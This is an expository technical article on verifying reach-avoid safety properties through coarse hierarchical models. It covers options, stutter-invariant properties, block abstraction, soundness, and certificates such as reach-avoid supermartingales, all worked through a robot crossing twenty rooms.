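# Verifying safety through hierarchical and temporally abstracted models

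## Safety verification, options and coarser models

Safety verification is the branch of engineering and computer science that tries to show, by proof or exhaustive calculation, that a system stays out of the states its designers want it to avoid. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs somebody tried, verification covers every run that a mathematical model of the system permits. This gives a much stronger result, but it is often impractical for a system with many states and a long task. One remedy is to verify a smaller, coarse model, which treats whole regions as single states and whole stretches of behaviour as single actions. The coarse model takes little computation to check, but the safety claim is about the original step-by-step model, called the fine model, and it is hard to know whether what holds in the coarse model also holds in the fine one.

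For example, a robot might have to cross 20 rooms in a row without driving into a stairwell. Each room has 1,000 fine states, such as the cells of a floor grid, and takes about 50 steps to cross. The fine model therefore has 20,000 states and a horizon (the number of steps over which the property must hold) of about 1,000. The coarse model has about 20 states, such as "in room 7", and a run through it takes about 20 actions, such as "cross room 7". The 1,000 fine states grouped into one coarse state are called a block. The robot enters a block at an entry state and leaves it at an exit state, and a wide doorway has several of each.

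### The fine model and the property

A fine model of this kind is usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the states, the actions available in each state and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, use a small grid of rooms in which the action "up" moves the agent one cell up with probability 2/3 and one cell in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If the agent moves into a wall, it stays where it was. The robot example can use the same probabilities.

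A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes using the history as well. Once the policy is fixed, only chance affects what happens, so every event has a definite probability.

The robot has to satisfy a reach-avoid property: reach a target (the far door of room 20) without passing through any bad state (the stairwell) on the way. Write x(s) for the probability of managing this from state s under policy π. Then x is 1 on the target, 0 on bad states and on states with no route to the target, and everywhere else

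x(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

This gives one linear equation per state. A typical safety claim is x(start) ≥ 0.99. For a deadline of N steps, a computer can set x to 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere, then apply the right-hand side of the equations N times.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes queries about whether at least one policy meets the threshold from queries about whether every policy does. Which kind is needed depends on who makes the choices in the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys applications of both kinds, including robotics models, where the choices belong to a controller that engineers want to design well, and security models, where they belong to an attacker. The equation takes the best action in each state when a controller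 chooses and the worst when an attacker does.

### Model checking and its limits

Model checking automates such calculations. The user supplies a finite model and a property in a formal language, and a program examines the whole state space and returns a verdict or a probability. Clarke's *Model Checking* traces the technique to the early 1980s, when it was developed by Clarke with E. A. Emerson and A. P. Sistla, and independently by Joseph Sifakis and J. P. Queille in Grenoble. Algorithms for checking probabilistic programs date from the same decade.

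Current tools are fast. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game in which the players must gather all the fruit before a raven arrives. The model has 22,469 states, and the model checker Storm found the best possible chance of winning, 0.6314, in 0.015 seconds. The 20-room robot model is about the same size, so it can be verified without a coarse model. It serves as an example here because the arithmetic is easy to follow.

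If the robot has a battery with 100 levels and each room has a door that may be open or shut, the number of states grows to 20,000 × 100 × 2²⁰, or about 2 trillion. This is the state explosion problem. In a system of concurrent processes, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of processes, and methods that list states one at a time can handle only fairly small examples (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2001, *Progress on the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking*). A compressed representation of the state space can make larger models manageable. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that relied on one for models of more than 10¹⁰ states. Such compression needs a good deal of regularity in the model, which a model of a cluttered building may not have.

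A long horizon makes verification harder in two ways. First, it requires more computation. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, and although the sweep described above avoids listing paths, it still has to update every state once per step. That takes 20,000 × 1,000, or 20 million, updates for the plain robot and about 2 × 10¹⁵ with doors and batteries. Second, small risks accumulate. A robot with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster at each step has a nearly 10% chance of disaster over 1,000 steps. To support a claim of 99% safety over those 1,000 steps, the per-step risk has to be about one in 100,000, and the model has to be accurate at that scale.

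### Options

Sutton and colleagues define an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The policy π picks the actions while the option runs. The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there. For the option "cross room 7", I contains the cells of room 7 and the doorway from room 6, π steers towards the doorway to room 8, and β is 0 inside the room and 1 at that doorway. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step. An option can have a time limit, say 80 steps, but then stopping depends on the elapsed time as well as on the cell. Sutton and colleagues call options semi-Markov if they depend in this way on what has happened since they began.

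An observer who sees the robot only when one option ends and the next begins sees a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions take a variable amount of time. Between two such moments 46 steps may pass, or 58. A semi-Markov decision process requires, for each state and action, an expected reward and a well-defined joint distribution of the next state and the time taken. Sutton and colleagues show that options supply these. The MDP determines the probability of each step. The option's π and β determine which actions follow and when they stop, and neither depends on anything that happened before the option began. So the starting state and the choice of option together determine the distribution of where and when the option ends.

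The same behaviour observed at every step is usually not Markov. An option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down can require different actions in the same state, so an observer cannot predict what comes next from the state alone.

For planning, Sutton and colleagues condense the distribution into one number for each pair of states. If p(s′, k) is the probability that option o, started in s, ends in s′ after exactly k steps, the option's model is

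P(s, o, s′) = Σ γᵏ · p(s′, k), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

where γ is a discount factor that makes later outcomes count for less. Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, point out that γ works like a chance of 1 − γ of dropping out at every step. That is tolerable when the aim is to collect reward quickly, but it ruins a safety probability. With γ = 0.9, the value in Sutton and colleagues' grid, a crossing that is certain to succeed in exactly 50 steps would score 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005. For an undiscounted reach-avoid property γ has to be 1, and P(s, o, s′) is then just the probability of ending in s′. (A deadline brings the durations back in.) Silver and Ciosek also show that such models combine by matrix multiplication: multiply the matrix for crossing room 7 by the matrix for crossing room 8, and the product describes crossing both.

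Silver and Ciosek trace the idea of options to the macro-operators of classical planning, fixed sequences of actions that a planner could treat as one. Two related methods appeared in reinforcement learning around the same time as options. Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell's hierarchies of abstract machines let a designer write part of the agent's behaviour as nested finite-state machines and leave the remaining choices to learning. Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ splits a task into subtasks and builds the value of the whole task from the values of its parts. Researchers in model checking developed a similar idea, hierarchical state machines, in which one state can stand for an entire further machine. The reinforcement learning work aimed at faster learning and planning rather than proofs of safety, so some of its conventions, including discounting, need changing before a verifier can use it.

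### Merging time steps and merging states

The coarse model of the 20 rooms merges both time steps and states, whereas options merge only time steps. McGovern, Precup and colleagues (1998), in *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs*, stress that they keep the original states and change only the timing of the actions. Options can still greatly reduce computation, because most states no longer require a decision. In one of the paper's examples, a reconnaissance plane must observe as many sites as possible and return to base before its fuel runs out. The original problem has billions of state-action pairs. Options that fly the plane to a site or back to base reduce this to 874,800, few enough to solve the problem exactly.

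For the robot, analysing each crossing separately takes roughly 1,000 × 50 updates per room, or 1 million for all 20 rooms, against 20 million for the flat check. The coarse model adds only a few hundred more. The total falls by a factor of 20 because the analysis no longer updates room 3 while the robot is in room 17. The gain is far larger when the model includes doors and batteries. If a door matters only inside its own room, the crossing option for that room has 1,000 × 100 × 2 = 200,000 states, and the 20 rooms together have 4 million, compared with 2 trillion in the flat model. But the coarse state has to include the battery charge, because the charge left after room 7 affects room 8.

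Merging time steps adds a separate danger, because an option's model records only where the option ends. If the robot cut across a bad cell at step 30 and reached the doorway at step 50, the model, with β as defined above, would count that as a successful crossing. The option therefore has to stop at bad states as well, or the model has to record that the robot touched one. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) gives an exact version of this condition for systems without choices. The method first turns the property into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels along a run and tracks whether the run satisfies the property. A single transition may then replace a sequence of transitions if the automaton ends up in the same position either way and the shortcut skips nothing that counts towards acceptance.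 In the paper's six-state example, this removes two states and leaves the probability of the property unchanged. On larger benchmarks, it made checking up to 18 times faster.

Suppose a coarse model merges all the cells of room 7 into one state, "in room 7". The doorway into the room is several cells wide, and the stairwell is close to its left side. A robot that enters on the right crosses safely with probability 0.99, and one that enters on the left with probability 0.90, so the merged state has no single correct probability of a safe crossing. Sutton and colleagues show that if the option models are correct, a plan made with options achieves the value the planner computed. Methods that merge states generally cannot guarantee this, even when their models are correct.

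Merging the states in a group loses nothing, however, if they all have the same relevant labels and, for each action, the same probabilities of moving to every other group. This relation is called bisimulation, and it preserves the probability of every property expressible in linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements about what happens over time. Merging states this way shrank the model of Volk and colleagues' board game by 95%, presumably because the game's four kinds of fruit are interchangeable. Matsumoto and colleagues consider the condition too strong for most realistic models, and no two states satisfy it in their own six-state example. The cells of a furnished room will rarely satisfy it either, so a verifier who wants one state per room will usually have to accept bounds instead of exact probabilities.

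### Soundness and the two directions of error

A method is sound if the fine model is safe whenever the method certifies the coarse model as safe. A sound method never certifies an unsafe system, though it may fail to certify some safe ones.

The coarse model can err by allowing behaviour that the system lacks. Suppose the verifier assigns room 7 the value of its worst entry state, 0.90. This is sound, since no entry state has a lower value. But if the robot always comes out of room 6 on the right, the figure is needlessly low, and the check may reject a safe robot. Such a false alarm wastes time, and the usual response is to refine the model by splitting the doorway into left and right and analysing that part again.

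The coarse model can also omit behaviour that the system has. A verifier who gives room 7 the figure 0.99 after looking only at right-hand entries has left out the runs that come in near the stairwell. The check passes, and nothing in its output indicates a problem. This false assurance is much worse than a false alarm, which at least prompts someone to look again. A learned coarse model, such as a latent world model (a neural network that predicts how its own compressed encoding of observations will change), can make both kinds of error at once.

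The effect of omitting behaviour from a model depends on whether that behaviour belongs to the robot or to its environment. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that a fixed set of options can exclude the best behaviour. For example, a door-opening skill fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. If the robot will use only the listed options, omitting its other possible behaviour reduces performance but leaves the safety guarantee intact. The guarantee is worthless, however, if the model omits something the environment might do, such as a person shutting a door when the robot is halfway through a crossing.

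The condition that the robot uses the listed options and runs them to the end is easy to break. Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent never does worse, by the measure it is planning for, if it abandons an option whenever switching looks better. In their navigation example, this shortens a trip from 600 steps to 474 because the agent can cut corners instead of touching each landmark. If somebody verified the robot with completed crossings and then let it interrupt them to save time, the verification would not cover its new behaviour. The theorem's guarantee would apply only to travel time, not to whether the robot avoids the stairwell.

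A soundness guarantee also applies only to the fine model, whose probabilities may be wrong. Volk and colleagues tried their board game with a slightly uncertain die, on which each face's probability could differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36. The players' best chance of winning was 0.7961 if the uncertainty was resolved in their favour and 0.4315 if it was resolved against them. Any comparable error in the robot's slip probabilities would carry over to even a faultless check of its 20,000 states, and to every coarse model derived from them.

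## Stating the safety property and choosing the levels

Before calculating anything, a verifier has to state the safety property and decide which fine-grained states to group into each block. The two decisions depend on each other. A rule about single steps no longer makes sense when 50 steps are combined into one action, and a block that contains both floor and stairwell cannot be classified as either safe or unsafe.

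"Stay out of the stairwell" is a poor property on its own, because a robot that never moves satisfies it. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated walking robot to cross a C-shaped maze while spending, on average, no more than 25 of the 500 steps in each run too close to a wall. An existing method called CUP averaged 6.8 such steps, but only because its robot stood still and never reached the goal. The paper's own method, ITES, averaged 15.2 and reached the goal in 88% of runs.

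A reach-avoid property requires the robot to reach a target as well as stay safe, so a robot that never moves can't satisfy it by safety alone. In temporal logic, the property is written "safe until target", with a strong "until" that requires the robot to arrive eventually. Krook, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Stutter Bisimulation for Abstraction and Controller Synthesis with Disturbance*, distinguish this from a weak "until", which a run can also satisfy by staying safe forever without arriving.

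The limit in the maze experiment also differs in kind from a reach-avoid probability. The ITES robot spent about 15 steps per run in the forbidden zone and still met the requirement. That may be acceptable if a violation means brushing a wall, but if it means hitting a person, the claim should be about the probability that a run contains any violation.

### Violations between decision points

Checking only at the doors misses whatever happens between them. A robot that is well clear of people at both doors of room 7 may still have hit someone halfway across.

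The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that, for drones providing network coverage, an option such as "serve hotspot" can still break limits on collisions, battery level, interference or delay. Gorbov and colleagues tested this kind of problem directly with ITES, which trains both an upper policy that picks nearby subgoals and a lower policy that steers towards them to avoid violations. When they removed the safety training from the lower policy, choosing safe subgoals still lowered the charges for violations a good deal, but the charges varied more because the robot could break the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal.

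Control engineers have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a digital controller reads its sensors only at intervals. Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*, call it common practice to ensure safety "for sampling times only". This assumes that the system cannot enter an unsafe state between readings. *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) states that the guarantee carries over to continuous time only if every trajectory that is correct at the readings is also correct between them. Yu and Dimarogonas (2019), in *Approximately symbolic models for a class of continuous-time nonlinear systems*, avoid this problem by dividing up only the state space and leaving time continuous.

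Another remedy is a safety margin. If the system moves no faster than M and the readings are δ apart, it can travel at most Mδ between them. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) shrinks the safe set by Mδ on all sides, so a system that is inside the smaller set at every reading never leaves the original one. For a robot that moves one cell per step and is checked at every step, the margin is one cell. If it is checked only at doors, 50 steps apart, the margin is 50 cells, which rules out the doorway of room 7 because the stairwell is only a few cells away. Margins work for short intervals, but for an option as long as a room crossing, the verifier has to analyse the states the robot passes through during the option and prove a separate reach-avoid guarantee for it.

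### Properties that survive merged steps

Even when the inside of each option is accounted for, some properties make no sense in the coarse model. Leslie Lamport identified the relevant distinction in *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983), which introduced invariance under stuttering. Stuttering means repeating the same state. If every fine state has a label, such as "room 7, safe", a normal crossing produces about 50 copies of that label in a row, where the coarse model has one. Two runs are stutter equivalent if their label sequences are identical once all repeats are deleted. *Stuttering Equivalence and Stuttering Invariance* (Merz, 2026) gives the example of the patterns abbccca and aaaabc, each repeated forever. Both reduce to abcabc… and so are equivalent. The pattern abac is not equivalent, because it returns to a before reaching c.

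Linear temporal logic has an operator "next", which refers to the following state. If two infinite runs are stutter-equivalent, a formula without "next" is true of both or of neither, so deleting repeats cannot change the verdict. Peled and Wilke (1997) proved the converse in *Stutter-invariant temporal properties are expressible without the next-time operator*: if a property expressible in the logic is insensitive to repeats, it can be written without "next". Merz's work includes a computer-checked proof of this theorem. A verifier who finds "next" in a specification should therefore try to rewrite the specification without it. For example, "at some moment the robot is in the doorway and at the next moment it is not" means the same as "the robot is in the doorway at some time and outside it at some later time", and the second version is safe to use in a coarse model.

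| Property | Survives merging of steps? | What the verifier has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the stairwell | Yes | Give the stairwell its own label |
| Reach room 20 without entering the stairwell | Yes | Also record runs that never leave a room |
| Recharge before entering room 12 | Yes | Give "charging" its own label |
| Brake on the step after the sensor detects a person | No | Check it in the fine model, or turn a breach into a bad state |
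| Reach room 20 within 1,200 steps | No | Add elapsed time to the coarse state |

All of this depends on deleting only repeated states. In Merz's definition, a valid way of sampling a run "never skips a non-stuttering step". Lamport (2018), in *Stuttering Steps*, compares a run to a video that can have any frame rate as long as every state the system reaches appears in at least one frame. The door-to-door check of room 7 violates this condition. Its coarse sequence is "room 6, room 7, room 8", all safe, but the fine sequence has "collision" in the middle.

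The number of repeats also has to be finite. A robot that circles in room 7 forever produces the same label forever, and a coarse model that moves it on to room 8 is wrong. Krook and colleagues handle this with two kinds of coarse step, one for blocks that the robot must eventually leave and one for blocks where it might stay. In a probabilistic model, runs that never leave the block make the probabilities of the other outcomes add up to less than 1. If the robot leaves room 7 by the far door with probability 0.97 and falls down the stairs with probability 0.01, it stays in the room forever with probability 0.02. Staying forever is a failure under a reach-avoid property, so rescaling the other two probabilities to add up to 1 would overstate the robot's safety by turning 0.97 into about 0.99.

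A next-step rule, such as the braking rule in the table, doesn't carry over directly to the coarse model, where "the next step" would mean "the next room", which is far too late to brake. The verifier can add one bit of memory to the fine model to record whether the sensor detected a person on the previous step, then mark as bad every state where that bit is on and the brakes are off. The rule becomes "never enter a bad state", which still applies after states are merged. The extra bit at most doubles the number of fine states.

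Deadlines fail for the same reason as next-step rules, since "within two steps" means "now, or next, or next after that". Song, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata*, study this for PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities. They define weak bisimulations, relations between states that ignore the number of intermediate steps, and show that these correspond to the part of PCTL without "next" and without step limits on "until".

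A coarse model can preserve a deadline if it counts time. *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines a coarse model with transition probabilities p(s′, h′ | s, o, h), the probability that option o, started in state s at time h, ends in state s′ at time h′. If the model counts every step up to a deadline of 1,200 steps, the 20 coarse states become 24,000 combinations of room and time. A clock that ticks every 10 steps reduces this to 2,400. If the verifier rounds the duration of each option up to a whole number of ticks, the coarse clock never runs behind the real one, so a run that meets the coarse deadline also meets the real one. A tick of 50 steps would be too crude here, because a crossing of 51 steps would count as 100, and 20 such crossings would appear to miss the deadline by taking 2,000 steps instead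 of 1,020.

### Drawing the blocks

Every state in a block needs the same label, because the coarse model has only one label per block. If room 7 and its stairwell formed a single block, labelling it safe would hide every fall, and labelling it unsafe would rule out the only route to room 8. Hsu and colleagues cautiously count a cell as safe only if it lies entirely within the safe set. For the robot, the obvious solution is to make the stairwell a separate block. All the bad cells in the building can share one coarse state, because the run fails as soon as the robot enters any of them, and what happens afterwards doesn't matter.

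The cautious rule wastes space when cells are large, since a large cell that touches an obstacle at one corner is lost completely. Small cells waste less space, but more of them are needed. Hsu and colleagues use several grids at once, each with cells twice as wide and time intervals twice as long as the one below. They aim to use coarse cells almost everywhere and fine ones close to obstacles. Their earlier algorithm often failed to do this, because it used a set of coarse cells only if the system could stay safe within those cells alone. The newer one also treats a cluster of fine cells as safe in the coarse grid once the finer analysis has shown that it is. In an example with a system that circles among obstacles, coarse cells then covered nearly all of the controlled region, and the computation took half the time.

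Blocks should also have few entries and exits. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) defines a block's entry states, for a given previous block, as the states in it that the system can reach from the previous block in one step. It places a block's exit states just outside the block, so an exit from one block is an entry to its neighbour. To describe a room exactly, the verifier needs a probability for each combination of entry and exit. If the doorways are three cells wide, that makes nine probabilities for a robot going from one door to the other.

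Adding exits takes more computation than adding entries. One backward calculation from an exit gives the probability of reaching it from every cell in the room, so additional entries require no further calculation, but each additional exit requires its own. One calculation in each of the 20 rooms takes about 1 million updates in total. Three exits per room bring this to 3 million, and 20 exits to 20 million, which is as much as checking the fine model directly. A room of 25 by 40 cells has at least 25 crossing points on any straight cut from wall to wall, so a boundary across open floor would eliminate the saving in computation. Doorways, corridors and lifts make better boundaries.

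### Dependence on the entry state

Even in a well-drawn block, the outcome can depend on where the agent enters. Cipollone and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid divided into three blocks, in which every move succeeds and the discount factor is 0.95. The agent enters the first block from the second and has to leave for the third. This takes 11 steps from one entry state and 21 from another, so the discounted chance of reaching the exit is 0.95¹¹, about 0.57, from the first state and 0.95²¹, about 0.34, from the second. If the coarse model represents this crossing as a single action with value 0.6, it is off by about 0.03 for the first entry state and 0.26 for the second.

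Every move in the grid succeeds, so these values differ only because of discounting. A reach-avoid property without a deadline would have the same value from both entries. With a deadline of 15 steps, success would be certain from one entry and impossible from the other. In the robot's room 7, the entries differ even without a deadline, with values of 0.99 from the right and 0.90 from the left.

The coarse model is then no longer Markov, because the probability of what happens next in room 7 also depends on the entry state and, through it, on what the robot did in room 6. Averaging does not solve the problem. Suppose that half of all runs keep to the left through rooms 7 and 8 and half keep to the right, and that room 8 has its hazard on the right instead of the left. Every run then crosses one room safely with probability 0.90 and the other with probability 0.99, so the probability of getting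 through both is 0.891. A coarse model that gives each room the average, 0.945, yields 0.893, which slightly overstates the robot's safety.

Cipollone and colleagues' own remedy is to make the coarse model's probabilities depend on the last two coarse states, the current block and the previous one. This works well for a room with two doors, where entering from room 6 is quite different from entering from room 8. It also keeps the model small in a row of 20 rooms, because there are only 38 ways of going from one room to a neighbouring one. But it cannot distinguish between entering through the left and right sides of one doorway, since the previous room is the same in both cases. For the same reason, it would not separate the two entries in the 0.57 and 0.34 example.

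A second remedy is to split the block by entry, with separate coarse states such as "in room 7, entered on the left" and "in room 7, entered on the right". With three-cell doorways and a robot that only goes forward, this gives 60 coarse states instead of 20. The coarse model is then Markov again, and exact, because each coarse state records a single fine state in which a crossing begins. Splitting by entry is better than cutting room 7 lengthwise, which would create a new boundary 40 cells long and add exits along it.

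The third remedy is to use the worst entry. Cipollone and colleagues build this into their main definition, which requires an option to come within a set tolerance of the coarse model's figures from every entry state. They prove that a plan made with such a model loses only a bounded amount of value in the fine model. In the grid example, a coarse value of 0.34 would pass with zero tolerance. However, the pessimism accumulates over many rooms. If all 20 rooms were like room 7, using 0.90 for each would give an overall probability of 0.12, even if the robot always entered on the right and its true probability was 0.82. Using the worst entry is therefore sensible where the entries are similar, but splitting is worth the trouble otherwise.

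The paper also gives a weaker definition that averages over the entry states, weighted by how often each occurs. This definition is easier to satisfy and suits learning from experience, but the weights depend on the other options in use. If engineers retrain the option for room 6 and the robot starts coming out on the left, the average for room 7 is out of date, even though the option for room 7 hasn't changed. For its learning algorithm, the paper explicitly assumes that options learned earlier remain good enough when the weights change. A verifier who expects parts of the system to be updated separately has good reason to prefer the worst-entry figure, because it holds whatever the robot does in room 6.

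### What the division saves

With one coarse state per room, the verifier replaces one analysis of 20,000 states with 20 analyses of 1,000 states each and one of 20 states. The total rises slightly, to 20,020 states, but the computer only has to hold one room in memory at a time, which takes about a twentieth of the space. Different machines can also work on different rooms.

The total falls only if rooms repeat. If the building has four room designs, the verifier needs four analyses of 1,000 states plus the coarse one, or 4,020 states. A hotel with 200 identical rooms would need one room analysis instead of 200. Cipollone and colleagues find the same pattern for learning. Their bound on the experience needed contains the square of the number of blocks, and when the blocks fall into K groups of equivalent blocks, K replaces one of the two factors. They credit the argument to Zheng Wen and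 colleagues, who showed that hierarchical learning has an advantage when K is much smaller than the number of blocks.

Equivalence is strict, however. Two rooms with the same floor plan are not equivalent if only one has a slippery floor, because the robot's move probabilities differ. To reuse an analysis, a verifier must either show that the layout, the move probabilities and the option's policy all match, or do the analysis once with worst-case figures that cover every room in the group.

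### When the horizon shrinks

The other possible saving is a shorter horizon. It reduces computation, and Klissarov and colleagues point out that it also reduces the accumulation of model errors, since a model of long actions covers the same stretch of time in fewer applications. Cipollone and colleagues' Proposition 7 gives two conditions for it. In their setting the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps for γ = 0.95, and the coarse model has a discount factor γ̄ of its own. The proposition states that, for every option and every entry state of a block,

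h ≥ (1 − γ̄) · max{1, V},

where h is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in the block and V is the discounted reward it collects there. The coarse model has to be admissible, meaning that for every option in the fine model it has an action at least as good.

The first condition is that the agent leaves blocks slowly. An option that takes exactly k steps to leave has h = 1 − γᵏ, so γ̄ must be at least γᵏ. If the quickest way out of any block takes 11 steps, γ̄ can be as low as 0.57, and the effective horizon can fall from 20 to about 2.3. If some option leaves a block in one step, γ̄ must equal γ and the horizon does not shrink.

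This condition is stricter than it looks because the proposition covers every option, including turning round. If the agent in the grid can step straight back through the door it has just used, it always has a one-step way out. A verifier can avoid this by fixing the list of options in advance, since a safety claim about a robot limited to the crossing options does not need admissibility. But accidental reversals still count. With the slip probabilities used here, a robot that has just entered room 8 has a one-in-nine chance of sliding back into room 7 on its next step, and each slide adds actions to the coarse run. Letting the crossing option continue until the robot is several cells inside room 8 makes these slides much rarer.

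The second condition is that rewards are sparse. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step has V = h/(1 − γ), which again forces γ̄ to equal γ. A reach-avoid property meets this condition because it gives a reward only once, at the target. A property that adds a penalty at every step, such as a limit on energy use or on time spent near people, violates it. Part of the difficulty is that the paper caps rewards in both models at 1, so a single coarse action cannot represent 50 steps that each give a reward of 1. A verifier can avoid that restriction by storing the total penalty for a crossing as one larger number.

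## Bounding what a single option can do

With the property stated and the blocks drawn, the verifier can take the options one at a time. For "cross room 7", the aim is a statement such as: from every entry state, the robot reaches the far doorway within 80 steps without touching the stairwell, with probability at least 0.98. This is an option guarantee. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, define it with a set of entry states I, a set of exit states F, a time limit T and a policy π. If σ(s) is the probability that π, started in s, reaches F within T steps, the requirement is

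σ(s) ≥ p for every s in I.

In the labyrinth example, touching lava ends the attempt in failure, so σ also covers avoiding lava. An option that gets stuck counts as failed when it reaches the time limit, so it can't hold up the whole task.

Most importantly, the bound must hold for every entry state. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the true probability of success can vary with the entry state, although their coarse model stores a single p. If that p is an average over the usual entries instead of the lowest value, a dangerous entry state can go unnoticed. Suppose the robot enters room 7 on the left in one run out of 20 and succeeds from there with probability 0.90. In the other runs, it enters on the right and succeeds with probability 0.99. The average is 0.9855, which would appear to meet a requirement of 0.98, even though a robot entering on the left fails one time in ten.

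### Exact calculation

If the room has finitely many states and known move probabilities, a program can calculate σ with the sweep described earlier for deadlines, starting from 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. After 80 rounds it has σ(s) for every cell, and the guarantee is the smallest value among the entry states. For a room of 1,000 cells, this takes 80,000 updates, which run in a fraction of a second. The method also works for a neural network policy, because the program can run the network once for each cell and record the action it outputs.

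Falsification, the search for a single run that breaks the rule, is a weaker alternative. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that it is good at finding bugs but offers no guarantee when it finds none.

Without a time limit, the program usually stops when the values hardly change from one round to the next. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* that this rule can lead to arbitrarily wrong results. Values that start at 0 rise towards the true value, so stopping early gives a probability that is too low. This is harmless when the program is calculating the probability of success, but it understates the danger when the program is calculating the probability of falling down the stairs. With a limit of 80 steps, the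 program does exactly 80 rounds, so the problem does not arise.

This method requires a list of states, but a real robot's states can't be listed because its position, heading and speed vary continuously.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

A certificate replaces the list with a function V that gives every state a number, roughly a measure of danger. If V meets certain conditions, a theorem supplies the guarantee, and the verifier only has to check the conditions. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale, a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions for some λ > 1 and ε > 0:

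1. V is at least 0 everywhere.
2. V is at most 1 on every entry state.
3. V is at least λ on every bad state.
4. From any state outside the target where V is at most λ, the expected value of V after one step is lower than its present value by at least ε.

These conditions imply that the robot reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. The proof follows V along a run and freezes it when the robot reaches the target or V reaches λ, whichever happens first. The frozen value is 0 if the robot reaches the target first and λ if V reaches λ first. A run of the second kind counts as a failure in the proof even if the robot has not yet touched a bad state.

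The value falls on average at every step until it freezes, so it is a supermartingale, a process that never rises on average. A supermartingale that never goes below 0 converges to a limit. That limit cannot lie strictly between 0 and λ, because there the value would keep losing ε per step on average. So with probability 1, the value ends at 0 or λ.

In the last step, V behaves like the coins held by a gambler who starts with 1 coin and plays games that are never in his favour. On average, he ends with at most 1 coin. If he ends with 10 coins with probability q and with nothing otherwise, his average is 10q, so q is at most 1/10. Similarly, V starts at 1 or less, so it ends at λ with probability at most 1/λ. A guarantee of 0.99 therefore needs λ = 100. The bound covers even the worst entry state because condition 2 applies to every entry state.

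The certificate sets no time limit, but condition 4 limits the average duration to 1/ε steps, because V starts at 1 or less and loses ε per step. If a crossing takes 50 steps on average, ε can be at most 0.02, so condition 4 guarantees at best that the robot exceeds 80 steps with probability at most 50/80, or about 0.63. A verifier who needs the deadline could add elapsed time to the state and treat being late as a bad state, but this adds a dimension to the state.

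*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) proves a tighter bound from the same kind of function. Its version of condition 4 requires V to fall on average to at most γ times its present value at each step, with γ below 1. If one step can change V by at most c, the robot needs at least N = (λ − 1)/c steps, rounded down, to get from an entry state to a bad one. By then the expected value of V is at most γᴺ times its starting value, so the failure probability is at most γᴺ/λ instead of 1/λ.

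With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.5, the paper gives a guarantee of 0.918 instead of 0.9 for λ = 10, and 0.9987 instead of 0.99 for λ = 100. The second figure is too optimistic because, close to a bad state, V is about 100 and must fall by 1% per step on average, or about 1, which is impossible if a step can change it by at most 0.5. When γ = 0.99, c has to be at least λ/100, so N stays below 100. The bound on failure therefore shrinks by a useful factor, but by at most 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, however large λ is.

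### Learning and checking the certificate

Finding V by hand is hard for a nonlinear system, so Žikelić and colleagues train a neural network to represent it. Their method alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts the V network and a policy network to reduce violations of the conditions at a set of sample states. The verifier then tries to prove that the conditions hold everywhere. If it finds a state where the proof fails, the learner adds that state to the set and trains again. The V network's output function ensures that condition 1 always holds.

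For conditions 2 and 3, the verifier divides the space into cells and pushes each cell through the network as a range of values, which yields guaranteed upper and lower limits on V. Condition 4 is harder because it involves an average over random disturbances. The verifier splits the disturbances into intervals, bounds V on each interval and weights the bounds by probability. It does this only at grid points, and demands a larger fall there to cover the states in between:

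E[V(next state)] < V(x) − τK, with K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. The Lipschitz constants L_V, L_f and L_π limit how steeply V, the system's dynamics and the policy can change. The term τK is the most that V and its expected next value can shift between a grid point and the states around it.

This margin makes the check sound, but it can require a very fine grid. Suppose L_V = 5, L_f = 1 and L_π = 3, so K = 25, and V falls by 0.02 per step. Then τ has to be below 0.0008. A square room with sides of 3 units needs about 14 million grid points at that spacing, and a system with six such dimensions would need more than 10²¹. The training therefore also penalises steep networks, because less steep ones can be checked on a coarser grid.

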